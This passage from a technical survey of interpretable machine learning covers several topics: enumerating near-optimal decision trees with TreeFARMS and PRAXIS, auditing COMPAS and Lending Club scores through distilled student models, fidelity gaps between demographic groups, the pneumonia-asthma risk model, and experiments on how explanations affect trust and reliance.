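Xin and colleagues compared TreeFARMS with methods that train many trees on resampled data or draw them from a probability distribution. On the small Monk2 benchmark, TreeFARMS found 10⁸ trees in about 46 seconds. In that time, one of the sampling methods found 488 distinct trees and the others found about 20,000, most of them outside the Rashomon set.

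With a complete list, a lender can look for properties that are hard to build into a training objective. She could discard every tree in which an extra late payment lowers the predicted risk, and then ask a loan officer to choose among the rest. The list also shows how far the best tree depends on particular records. Xin and colleagues prove that if someone removes a share q of the cases, the new best tree is already in the original set, provided that:

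```
ε ≥ 2q / (best score)
```

With a best score of 0.35, a tolerance of 5.7% is enough to cover the removal of any 1% of applicants.

### PRAXIS: a faster approximation

The time and memory that TreeFARMS needs can grow exponentially with the number of variables and the tree depth. PRAXIS, by Heile and colleagues, is faster but isn't guaranteed to find every near-optimal tree. For each possible split, it uses a quick method to build one good subtree on each side. If their combined loss exceeds the limit, it discards the split. Otherwise it searches both sides, and if it finds a subtree with lower loss on one side, it raises the limit for the other side by the difference.

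The quick method can overestimate the score. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants and each leaf adds as much to the score as ten errors. Measured in errors, the cut-off of 0.385 is then 385. If the quick subtrees score 205 and 190, the total is 395 and PRAXIS drops the split. If the best possible subtrees score 200 and 180, the total is only 380, so PRAXIS has missed at least one tree that belonged in the set. It doesn't return trees that fall outside the set, because it computes each tree's actual score before returning it.

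The table shows running time and peak memory for trees of depth five, with λ = 0.02 and a 3% tolerance. SORTeD is another exact method. The FICO row uses a version of the home-equity data with 2,502 applications.

| Data set | Cases | Yes-or-no variables | PRAXIS | SORTeD | TreeFARMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 0.09 s, 130 MB | 7 s, 164 MB | 65 s, 3,742 MB |
| FICO | 2,502 | 65 | 0.38 s, 141 MB | 52 s, 314 MB | did not finish |
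| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 0.79 s, 292 MB | 11 min, 1,068 MB | 9 min, 28,336 MB |
| Credit | 30,000 | 225 | 26 s, 250 MB | 18 h, 14,301 MB | did not finish |
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | 35 s, 279 MB | 34 h, 22,013 MB | did not finish |
| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | 40 min, 21,538 MB | did not finish | did not finish |

"Did not finish" means the method exceeded 90 hours or 200 GB of memory. The memory figures include loading the software and data, which probably accounts for most of the memory PRAXIS used on the smaller data sets.

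On 22 data sets where an exact method could find all the good trees, PRAXIS found at least 98% of them on average, and at least 99.9% on FICO. No complete set of good trees was available for the largest problems, so Heile and colleagues could only show that PRAXIS found many more than other approximate methods did.

These results make it practical to search for a good small tree, but they don't show that the tree will match a black box's accuracy. Both programs define the Rashomon set relative to the best tree in the class, using training data. If a boosted ensemble is five points more accurate than that tree, the program may still return millions of "near-optimal" trees, and the ensemble may outperform all of them on new applicants. A lender therefore has to test the chosen tree against the ensemble separately.

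### What many published models reveal

Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that each additional near-optimal model released reveals more about the training data. A lender with millions of good trees would face this risk if it published some of them, for example to show an applicant or a regulator how much the decision depended on the choice of model.

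They show that a single small tree can reveal little about its training data. The information it contains about that data grows at most in proportion to its number of leaves times the logarithm of the number of variables. A ten-leaf tree has nine splits, and naming one of 65 variables takes about six bits, so its choice of variables amounts to about 54 bits. Its shape and predictions add a few more, but the total is still very small compared with the records of 2,502 applicants. Another tree may group the same people differently, though, and someone who has both trees can combine what they reveal. On COMPAS, an attacker reconstructed the data more accurately as Hsu and colleagues disclosed more varied collections of trees.

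Variety also helps the lender if someone learns to fool one model by changing a few answers on the form, because the lender can switch to an equally accurate model that relies on other variables, without retraining. Hsu and colleagues find that this same variety also increases the leak. A lender can keep most of the benefit by publishing only the tree in use and holding the others in reserve. If an applicant wants to know how many good models would have accepted her, the lender can report the proportion, which probably reveals much less than releasing the models.

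### Using an ensemble to guide the search

A lender can use an ensemble without copying its predictions. McTavish and colleagues' *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2022) takes guesses from a boosted ensemble to speed up the search for the best small tree. The ensemble helps in three ways:

- **Thresholds.** A variable such as debt may have thousands of possible thresholds. The method keeps those that the ensemble uses, then removes the least important ones until the ensemble's performance drops. The search considers only the thresholds that remain.
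- **Depth.** The size of the ensemble gives a guess at how deep a single tree must be to have similar expressive power.
- **Bounds.** The search assumes that no subtree will make fewer errors on a group of cases than the ensemble does. Once it has a solution that good for the group, it stops looking for a better one.

The outcomes still decide which tree is best:

```
distillation:     share of cases where s(x) ≠ T(x)   +  C · size(s)
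guided search:    share of cases where s(x) ≠ y      +  λ · leaves(s)
```

Here s is the small tree, T is the ensemble and y is the observed outcome. Suppose the ensemble predicts repayment for a group of 100 applicants, 55 of whom defaulted. A distilled tree that puts them in one leaf will label the leaf "repay", which gives it perfect fidelity to the ensemble but 55 errors. A guided search will label the leaf "default" and make 45 errors. It will then stop, because 45 is already fewer than the ensemble's 55, even if splitting the group would reduce the errors to 20.

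A bad bound can harm the result only through cases that the ensemble misclassifies and the best tree gets right, called corrections in the first section. If the best tree would correct the ensemble on 2% of all cases, the returned tree's score is at most 0.02 worse than the best tree's, given the same thresholds and depth limit. A bad threshold guess is harder to detect, because the search never tests the thresholds that were removed.

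Heile and colleagues used the threshold guesses to prepare most of their data sets for PRAXIS. The running times they report therefore depend partly on an ensemble that had already reduced the number of variables, and PRAXIS could not recover trees that needed other thresholds.

### Where complex models keep their lead

Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains on images, but argues that some interpretable designs can match it there. Small trees can also do badly on tabular data. Even a soft decision tree trained with an ensemble's help was about 15 percentage points less accurate than the ensemble on Frosst and Hinton's task of identifying capital letters from a short table of measurements. Identifying letters involves little of the randomness that affects loan defaults, so an accurate model has to make more fine distinctions than a small tree can.

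Newer black boxes may widen the accuracy gap over simple models on other data sets. Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on synthetic tables (a "tabular foundation model"), outperformed tuned boosted trees on data sets of up to 10,000 cases. The result does not show how far a small tree or additive model would fall behind on credit data. But Rudin suggests measuring the Rashomon set from the accuracy of boosted trees, and if a more accurate model replaces them as the reference, some simple models will fall outside the tolerance. A 2018 claim that interpretability does not reduce accuracy on a data set therefore needs to be checked against the black boxes available in 2026.

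Some reported gaps reflect poor searches for a simple model. Rudin objects to comparisons between recent neural networks and CART, which dates from 1984, and adds that journals often reject papers that find little difference between algorithms. The born-again trees bear her out. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer's pruned single trees were almost as accurate as forests that clearly outperformed CART, so accurate small trees existed and CART had missed them. (The forests had only ten shallow trees each, so a larger ensemble might have kept some of its lead.)

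That example also supports distillation, because the researchers found the trees by copying the forest. A teacher's smoothed labels also helped Frosst and Hinton's trees, but in one of Mairhöfer and colleagues' simulations, an ordinary tree fitted to the outcomes beat all 12 students. None of these experiments compared a distilled tree with the best tree that an exhaustive search could fit to the outcomes, so they don't show how much of the teacher's help a better search would have made unnecessary.

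### When each route should do better

The number of labelled cases is probably the most important factor. Suppose a leaf contains m past applicants with a true default risk of 0.4. The observed share of defaults has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / m):

| Applicants in the leaf | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 25 | 9.8 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 1.5 percentage points |

A teacher can improve on the leaf with 25 records if its average prediction there is usually within about ten points of the truth. For the leaf with 1,000 records, the teacher's average would have to be within 1.5 points, and the teacher learned from the same records. A small hospital with 300 patients may therefore gain a lot from distillation if it has access to a model trained on 100,000 patients. A bank with 10,000 repayment records that wants a ten-leaf tree has less to gain. If the bank also finds that logistic regression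 and boosted trees perform similarly, it should search for a simple model directly.

Distillation is also the obvious way to build a surrogate, and it may be the only way if the outcomes are confidential and the modeller can only query the teacher.

The two approaches can be combined. A lender could use PRAXIS to list the near-optimal trees, then pick the one that agrees most with a trusted ensemble. Fidelity to the ensemble would then only decide between trees that already fit the outcomes well.

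On data like the letter measurements, neither route gives a small tree that is nearly as accurate as the black box, so someone has to decide whether a readable model is worth the extra errors. Rudin proposes that organisations introducing a black box for high-stakes decisions be required to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. Her stricter proposal would forbid the black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A regulator would then have to define equal performance, and a test on 2,000 applicants is too small to distinguish a one-point difference reliably from none.

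## Copying recidivism and loan scores: what average fidelity hides

When a company keeps its scoring model secret, outsiders usually can't run it on their own inputs. They may still be able to get records of the scores it gave real people and what those people did later. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) uses such records to audit several scores, including COMPAS. Its student model, trained to imitate a score, gives clues to how that score works.

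### Two models trained on the same records

Tan and colleagues train two additive models on the same people and the same variables. The student learns to predict the score, while the outcome model learns to predict what happened, such as a rearrest, without using the score. If the score puts more weight on a variable than the outcomes justify, the two models should differ on that variable.

Both are additive models, with optional terms for pairs of variables:

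```
prediction = h₀ + Σ h_j(x_j) + Σ h_jk(x_j, x_k)
```

Here h₀ is the constant, h_j is the curve for variable j, and h_jk is the extra contribution from the pair of variables j and k. Suppose the constant is 4.4, the average COMPAS score in the records, and the curve for age is +1.2 at age 25 and −0.8 at age 50. If no pair includes age, a 25-year-old scores two points higher than a 50-year-old with the same record.

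The program builds the curve by adding up many short trees that test only age, so the curve can bend anywhere. A linear model has to use one slope for all ages. In an earlier version of the work, *Detecting Bias in Black-Box Models Using Transparent Model Distillation*, Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2017) also tried linear models, which showed no difference in how the score and the outcomes varied with age. The additive models showed a clear difference at 18 and 19.

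To compare the models, the auditor subtracts one curve from the other at each value and checks whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. Both curves come from the same people, so their random errors are related, and the variance of the difference has to allow for this:

```
Var(difference) = Var(student's curve) + Var(outcome curve) − 2 · Cov(student's curve, outcome curve)
```

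The curves also have different units, because the student predicts points and the outcome model predicts log-odds. In the 2017 version, Tan and colleagues rescale the curves to have the same spread, which preserves their shape but not their size. For a variable with only two values, such as sex, the rescaled curves can differ only in direction.

### Checks on scores with known inputs

Tan and colleagues first tested the method on a score whose formula was public. The score estimates whether a person stopped by the New York police has a weapon, giving three points for a suspicious object, one for signs of criminal activity and one for a bulge in the clothing. They applied the formula to 126,457 stops and gave the student 40 variables. The student recovered all three weights and gave every other variable a weight of zero.

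The second test used a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The published records have 16 variables, and the police say the score uses eight of them. The student gave almost no weight to the other eight, which include race and sex.

In both tests, the records apparently contained every important input to the score, so the student could copy the score without using one variable as a stand-in for another. The COMPAS records probably lack at least one important input.

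### What the COMPAS student found

For COMPAS, the two models have six variables to work with. On the number of prior offences, the student and the outcome model mostly agree. Tan and colleagues report differences on three other variables:

- **Age.** The student predicts low risk at 18 and 19, where the outcome model predicts the highest risk. The models also differ above age 70.
- **Race.** The student predicts higher risk for African-American defendants, and lower risk for white defendants, than the outcomes suggest.
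- **Sex.** The student predicts higher risk for women, and lower risk for men, than the outcomes suggest.

Some of these differences are based on few people. Only 0.5% of the defendants, about 30, are over 70. Rearrests are also an imperfect standard, because they may reflect past discrimination against African Americans.

Tan and colleagues suggest that COMPAS may be too simple to represent how age interacts with other variables. In their data, being very young interacted strongly with sex, charge severity and length of jail stay. If COMPAS can't lower its risk scores for only some teenagers, it might lower them for all teenagers.

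The 2017 version called COMPAS "biased" for some ages and races, while the 2018 version says that COMPAS disagrees with the outcomes. The weaker wording is more appropriate because the student model copies COMPAS poorly. The table gives R squared, calculated from the errors and standard deviations that Tan and colleagues reported in 2017. It also covers the loan grades of Lending Club, an online lender.

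| Student | COMPAS score | Lending Club grade |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Additive model | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| Random forest | 0.48 | 0.98 |

The additive student explains only about half of the variance in COMPAS scores, and its typical error is two points on a scale from 1 to 10. The random forest does no better, so requiring the student to be readable is not the cause of the error. A shortage of data doesn't seem to be the cause either. When Tan and colleagues added 3,000 people who had scores but no recorded outcomes, the error fell only from 2.00 to 1.98 points, and training on just 1,000 people raised it only to 2.1.

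### The test for missing inputs

The remaining explanation is that COMPAS uses information missing from the records. Suppose it uses a defendant's history of drug use, which also predicts rearrest. Neither the student nor the outcome model has this variable, so both will tend to be wrong about the same people. Tan and colleagues therefore test whether the two models' errors are correlated.

The 95% confidence interval for the correlation between the student's errors and the outcome model's errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and 0.00 to 0.03 for Lending Club. Even a correlation of 0.1 can reflect a missing variable with a large effect on the COMPAS score, because rearrest is so hard to predict that most of the outcome model's error is random. If a missing variable explained half of the student's remaining variance and 2% of the outcome model's, the correlation between their errors would be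 √0.5 × √0.02 = 0.1. The test can't detect an input that affects the score but has no relation to the outcome. An auditor might most want to know about such an input, since there would be no good reason to include it in the score.

Missing inputs also change what the race curve means. Tan and colleagues stated in 2017 that COMPAS does not use race as an input, though in 2018 they wrote that its inputs were unknown. Suppose a score does not use race but adds two points for drug use, which is missing from the records. If 40% of one racial group and 20% of another use drugs, and the groups are otherwise alike, a student that has race as a variable will give the first group 2 × (0.40 − 0.20) = 0.4 more points than the second. The first group does score higher on average, but a reader who concluded that the score uses race would make the mistake that Rudin and colleagues attribute to ProPublica.

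Comparing the student with the outcome model helps, because the outcome model also lacks drug use as a variable and will also use race as a stand-in for it. But the two effects cancel only if the COMPAS score gives drug use the weight that the outcomes justify. So the difference on race may come from how COMPAS uses race, how it uses something correlated with race, or both.

### What the loan student found

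The Lending Club student is a much better copy, and the test showed no sign of missing inputs. The loans date from 2007 to 2011. In the outcome model, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans issued in 2007 and 2008, around the time of the subprime crisis, than for later ones. The student showed the same pattern, but much more weakly. Tan and colleagues suggest that Lending Club updated its model cautiously, so its grades lagged behind economic conditions.

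The outcome model learned from defaults that happened after Lending Club had graded the loans. A lender in 2007 could not have had that information, so the difference does not necessarily mean that Lending Club's model was bad.

### For whom the copy is faithful

An R squared of 0.97 is still an average over all borrowers, and a student can have high average fidelity while copying the teacher badly for some of them. Suppose a lender tests a student on 1,000 applicants from two groups:

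| Group | Applicants | Disagreements | Fidelity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 800 | 24 | 97% | 96% to 98% |
| Smaller | 200 | 36 | 82% | 77% to 87% |
| All | 1,000 | 60 | 94% | 93% to 95% |

The student's average fidelity is 0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 82% = 94%, so it disagrees with the teacher on 60 of 1,000 applicants. The smaller group has a fifth of the applicants but 36 of the 60 disagreements. Its members are six times as likely as the others to receive an explanation for a decision that the teacher did not make.

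In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured such gaps on four data sets. They compared men and women in the Adult data and in a set of 21,139 intensive-care patients, where the models predicted death. They also compared five racial groups among 20,427 law students, where the models predicted passing the bar exam, and two racial groups among 6,150 defendants from the COMPAS records. For the defendants, the teacher was a model the researchers had trained on rearrests, not COMPAS itself.

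The students were additive models and small trees. The researchers also tested LIME, which fits a separate linear model around each case. Another local method, SHAP, had no gaps when it used all the variables, because it then reproduces the teacher's predictions by design. None of the models used the group itself, such as sex or race, as a variable.

The table shows the results when the teacher was a neural network. The first number in each cell is the average fidelity minus the fidelity for the worst-served group, and the second is the mean difference in fidelity between pairs of groups, both in percentage points. In the lending example, these would be 12 and 15.

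| Data set | Additive model | Small tree | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.8 / 2.4 | 1.1 / 3.4 | 6.9 / 20.6 |
| Law students | 13.5 / 7.3 | 11.5 / 7.4 | 21.4 / 12.2 |
| Intensive care | 1.2 / 2.2 | 1.1 / 2.0 | 0.8 / 1.4 |
| Defendants | 0.2 / 0.6 | 0.9 / 2.3 | 0.9 / 2.4 |

The gaps for interpretable student models are large only in the data on law students. In the data on defendants they are among the smallest, so these results are weak evidence of a problem in criminal justice.

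When one class is rare, agreement on labels can hide a gap in fidelity between groups. The logistic regression teacher predicted survival for 96% of the intensive-care patients, so a student that always predicted survival would have had 96% fidelity. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore also measured how often a student ranks a patient the teacher predicted would die above one it predicted would survive. For the small tree copying this teacher, the fidelity gap between men and women was 1.2 points by labels but 8.1 points by ranking.

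### Why some groups lose more

Training minimises average disagreement, so a small group has little influence on the student. With the earlier penalty of 0.002 per leaf, a new leaf for a group that makes up 20% of the population is worth adding only if it corrects the student's predictions for more than 1% of the group. For a group that makes up 1% of the population, the threshold is 20%. If every leaf had to hold at least 10% of the training cases, the smaller group could not have a separate leaf.

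This matters only if the teacher's predictions depend on different things in the small group. If the predictions follow the same pattern in both groups, a student that fits the large group will fit the small one too. That may be why, for the trees and additive models, Balagopalan and colleagues found that the worst-served group was the majority in 7 of 16 cases.

People near the decision threshold also lose more, because a small error there changes the predicted class. Suppose the student's probabilities differ from the teacher's by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the threshold is 0.5:

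| Teacher's probability | Chance that the student predicts the other class |
|---|---|
| 0.52 | 34% |
| 0.60 | 2% |
| 0.90 | practically zero |

A group with many members near the threshold will therefore have lower fidelity, even if the student copies everyone's probability equally well. Balagopalan and colleagues did not measure how much of the fidelity gaps they found comes from this.

To test whether an unfair teacher causes the gaps, they retrained the neural network while a second model tried to guess each person's group from the network's predictions, and penalised the network when the second model guessed correctly. For trees on the law data, the mean gap in label agreement fell from 7.4 points to 0.8, but the gap in ranking rose from 5.8 to 7.0. Making the teacher's pass rates nearly equal across races also made it predict that over 99% of students would pass, which a student model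 can easily copy.

Leaving out sex or race does not remove all information about it, because the other variables can partly predict it. When the researchers used only ten intensive-care variables that reveal little about sex, the gaps in label agreement fell to at most 0.6 points. The gaps for trees still reached 6.6 points when measured by ranking.

### Remedies

When training the trees, Balagopalan and colleagues repeated cases from the smaller groups until all groups were the same size. This did not reliably reduce the gaps in fidelity, and it greatly widened the one for an intensive-care teacher. Repeating cases gives a group more weight but adds no new information about it. A modeller who can query the teacher could instead add synthetic cases that resemble the small group, but outsiders auditing COMPAS can't query it.

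For LIME, the researchers trained each local model, gave more weight to the cases it got wrong, and trained it again. With neural network teachers, this reduced the gaps on three of the four data sets, but not on the defendant data. Some gaps of one to two points remained.

Their simulation of law school admissions estimates how a gap in fidelity might affect decisions. An imaginary admissions officer sees a model's prediction and an explanation that may be poor. When the model is right, the officer decides correctly 92.8% of the time with a good explanation and 90% with a poor one. When the model is wrong, the officer does slightly better with a poor explanation (68%) than with a good one (65%), because a poor explanation makes the officer more suspicious. If the model is right 89% of the time, a group with 15 points less fidelity gets about 0.3 percentage points fewer correct decisions,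 or about 200 among 60,000 applicants, which is close to the researchers' own estimate. But two of the four probabilities come from a study of people judging beer reviews, and the other two are assumptions, so the simulation shows how harm could arise more than how large it would be.

### Related results from 2025 and 2026

The more recent studies below found similar problems, though none repeats the 2022 comparison. *Faithful to What?* (2025) fitted a linear student to a neural network that predicts California house prices. The student's fidelity score was about 0.65 on ordinary cases and in high-income areas, but 0.289 in low-income areas. The student was much less accurate than the network on ordinary cases but more accurate than the network in high-income areas, even though its fidelity was nearly the same in both.

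*Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) tested explanations of text classifiers on pairs of sentences that differ only in words such as "he" and "she", and found that the explanations differed in faithfulness. Because the sentences are otherwise identical, this can't be due to men and women having different circumstances.

*Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025), whose students were not readable models, found that students often became more biased than their teachers and often disagreed widely with them on data unlike the training data. *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026) compared true-positive and false-positive rates between groups on a test set of 2,000 people from the Adult data. The largest gap between races grew from 0.431 for the teacher to 0.490 for the student, while the gap between men and women shrank from 0.093 to 0.080. The racial comparison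 included any group with at least 20 people in the test set, so a few people could have changed it noticeably.

### What to report besides the average

Balagopalan and colleagues advise practitioners to measure fidelity separately for each group. They suggest that choosing the student with the highest fidelity for its worst-served group may be better than aiming for equal fidelity, which a student can achieve by copying the teacher equally badly for every group.

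Reports should give the number of cases and a confidence interval alongside each group's fidelity. With 30 people and a fidelity of 82%, the standard error is seven percentage points, so an auditor could easily miss a serious gap between groups or find one that does not exist. Small samples are a particular problem for combined groups such as older Black women, which the 2022 study left out for that reason.

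A lender should also report fidelity separately for applicants near the threshold and for each class the teacher predicts. If the student matches the teacher's decision for 98% of all applicants but for only 70% of those the teacher refuses, it is a poor source of explanations for refused applicants, who are the most likely to ask for them.

Research has shown that a high-fidelity student model can look fairer than the teacher it copies. An auditor should therefore compare approval rates by group using the teacher's decisions, which are already on record, rather than the student's.

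## A pneumonia risk model and the argument that interpretability supports trust

Tan and colleagues used outcomes as the standard for judging COMPAS and Lending Club's grades. Outcomes can mislead, though, because they depend on how people were treated. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project in which misleading outcomes nearly put patients at risk. The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients.

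### The asthma rule

One of the project's methods learned rules, including one that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which reduced their risk enough to make it lower than that of the others. A hospital that used the rule to send them home would have withheld that treatment.

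The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one data set, the network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. On a second data set, the network's AUC was only about 0.02 higher than that of logistic regression.

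The researchers assumed that the network had also learned the asthma pattern. They knew several ways to fix that, such as retraining it without the asthma variable, but they decided not to use the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned to recommend sending them home too. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had learned the same asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

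This caution meant giving up accuracy. On the first data set, the network would have correctly ranked about 86 of every 100 pairs made up of a patient who died and one who survived, and logistic regression about 77.

### The additive model

Caruana and colleagues returned to the second data set two decades later with an additive model that included terms for pairs of variables. The data had 46 variables for 14,199 patients, 10.9% of whom died. They trained the model on whether each patient died, not on another model's predictions, so it is not an example of distillation.

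The researchers trained 100 versions of the pneumonia risk model on resampled data and averaged them into an ensemble. The average of 100 additive scores is also an additive score, because the 100 curves for age average into a single curve, as do the curves for every other term. Averaging therefore turns this kind of ensemble into one readable model, with no student model and no loss of fidelity.

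The table shows the AUC on new patients. The second task was to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The pneumonia test set had 4,352 patients. If about 470 of them died, each AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.011, so the order of the models is less certain than it looks in the table. Testing the models on the same patients makes the comparison somewhat more precise. The table doesn't include a neural network, but Caruana wrote in the conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the additive model was as accurate as the best networks from the original project.

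The asthma pattern appeared in the additive model as a term that lowered the risk. The model adds up its terms as log-odds. Suppose a patient's other terms add up to −1.5, which is a risk of 18%. An asthma term of −0.3 lowers that risk to 14%. A doctor can set the asthma term to zero without changing the other terms, which returns the risk to 18%.

Zero is still too low, because asthma patients are at much higher risk if they are not in hospital. But few asthma patients in the records went without intensive care, so the data can't be used to estimate how much higher, and the doctor has to choose a number using medical knowledge. The correction makes the model safer, but it will probably lower the model's AUC on the test patients, because they received the same intensive care as the training patients.

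Caruana and colleagues found two more suspicious terms. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because those patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The 1990s team had not noticed either pattern, even though some of its models were readable.

The readmission model is much harder to inspect. It has more than 4,000 terms, so Caruana and colleagues showed only the six that added most to the risk for each of three patients. A doctor could use such a list to check one prediction, but would miss a harmful pattern in a term that wasn't on it.

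### From readability to trust

The argument that readability makes a model more trustworthy has four steps:

1. People who can read a model can find errors that a test on past records would miss.
2. People affected by a decision can see the reasons for it and dispute them.
3. Developers can correct a fault without changing the rest of the model.
4. Courts and regulators can hold an organisation responsible for a rule that its staff read and approved.

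The pneumonia case is good evidence for the first and third steps, provided the reader knows how hospitals treat asthma. A programmer might have left the rule in place, since it fits the data.

Rudin's example for the second step is COMPAS, which needs more than 130 entries about each defendant. If clerks mistype 1% of them, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%. She says a three-rule model using only age and the number of past crimes is equally accurate. It needs two entries, so the chance of a mistake is 2%, and the defendant can check both. She also points out that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and that many judges may not know this.

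The fourth step is a claim about institutions that the pneumonia study did not test. Editing a model by hand would at least make responsibility easier to trace, because a hospital could record who chose the new asthma term and why.

Even if all four steps hold, they show only that a readable model can deserve trust, not that people will trust it or that they will do so in the right cases. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. They call reliance appropriate when a clinician follows the model where it is better than she is and ignores it where it is worse. Trust is warranted when it leads to such reliance.

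How much people say they trust a model is a poor guide to how much they rely on it. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study of 223 dermatologists in which self-reported trust explained at most 24% of the variance in reliance. In the pilot study *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, the participants, mostly nurses, reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in correct ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

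### Rudin's objection to surrogates

Rudin argues that a surrogate can't provide warranted trust. If it agrees with the black box on 90% of cases, its explanation is wrong for the other 10%, and a user who can't tell which explanations are wrong can't rely on any of them. If it agreed on every case, she says, the black box would be unnecessary.

A hospital that runs both models knows where their predictions differ and could withhold the explanation in those cases. The other 90% of explanations would still be unreliable because, as Rudin also points out, the surrogate may use different variables from the black box.

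Neither problem arises when the student replaces the black box, because the path through the student is then the actual reason for each decision. A ten-leaf tree may still misclassify patients who should not be sent home, but the hospital can check the tree's decisions against patient outcomes.

### What a student inherits from its teacher

If the teacher has learned the asthma error, a faithful student will learn it too. Suppose that 6% of the pneumonia patients with asthma in the records died, compared with 11% of the others, but that 20% of those with asthma would have died without intensive care. A teacher trained on these records predicts a risk of death of about 6% for a typical asthma patient. An additive student that copies it will have an asthma term of about −0.66 in log-odds, which a doctor can see and change.

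A very small student may hide the error instead. A ten-leaf tree might never split on asthma, especially if few patients have it. If a tenth of the patients in a leaf have asthma, the leaf predicts 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 6% = 10.5% for everyone in it. A reader would find no asthma rule and might conclude that the tree is safe, although it predicts only about half the risk that asthma patients would face at home. An additive model with 56 terms, like the one for pneumonia, is better for finding this kind of error than such a small tree.

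Training more models on the same records does not help. The 25 models in the reconciliation experiment would probably all predict lower risk for patients with asthma, and the validation outcomes would match those predictions. Tan and colleagues' comparison of a student with an outcome model would not reveal the error either, because both models would contain it.

### Experiments with apartment prices

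In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether readable models lead to warranted trust. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some saw a model that used two variables (bathrooms and floor area), and others saw one that used eight. Half of each group could see the coefficients, which made four groups. A fifth group had no model. The two models gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model. Participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the apartment's price themselves.

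People who saw the two-variable model with its coefficients were the best at guessing its predictions. But on ten ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-variable model as a black box, even though they reported slightly more confidence in it. On average, participants would have done better if they had copied the model's predictions.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

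A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave the same results. In the third, 1,000 people made their own estimates before they saw any model, and seeing the coefficients no longer affected how well they corrected the mistake. In the fourth, with 800 people, the harm from showing the coefficients returned but essentially disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms. The researchers suggest that the coefficients overloaded people with information and distracted them from the apartment.

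The participants were laypeople and the model was a regression, so doctors using a short tree might behave differently. The researchers designed the three-bathroom apartment after seeing in the coefficients that the model overvalued bathrooms, and they say this would have been harder with a black box. The same coefficients that helped them find this flaw hindered participants who were estimating one price after another. Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, similarly distinguish explanations that help developers question a model from explanations meant to increase users' trust, and argue that researchers have neglected the first kind.

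### Controlled studies with clinicians

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 found that explanations make medical advice more persuasive whether it is right or wrong. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 257 medical students to make 3,855 diagnoses with AI advice. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right, which it was in 73% of cases, and lowered accuracy when it was wrong. Another version of the paper, *AI Transparency Paradox*, reports a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6. With those figures, the net gain is 0.73 × 4.3 − 0.27 × 4.6, or about 1.9 points, and it would be zero if the advice were right only about half the time.

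*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 46 physicians. When a language model's advice came with a citation, physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34% without a citation. But physicians who had been right resisted wrong advice 35% of the time, down from 92%. At those rates, citations improve physicians' accuracy only if the model is right in more than 57% of the cases where exactly one of the physician and the model is right.

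Beginners may gain nothing from explanations. In a randomised trial with 111 medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that misleading explanations lowered accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it (*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*). Experience seems to give some protection against wrong advice. In a study of skin diagnosis, language-model explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1% when it was wrong, according to Digital Health Insights. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that wrong advice did not mislead primary care clinicians in the same study.

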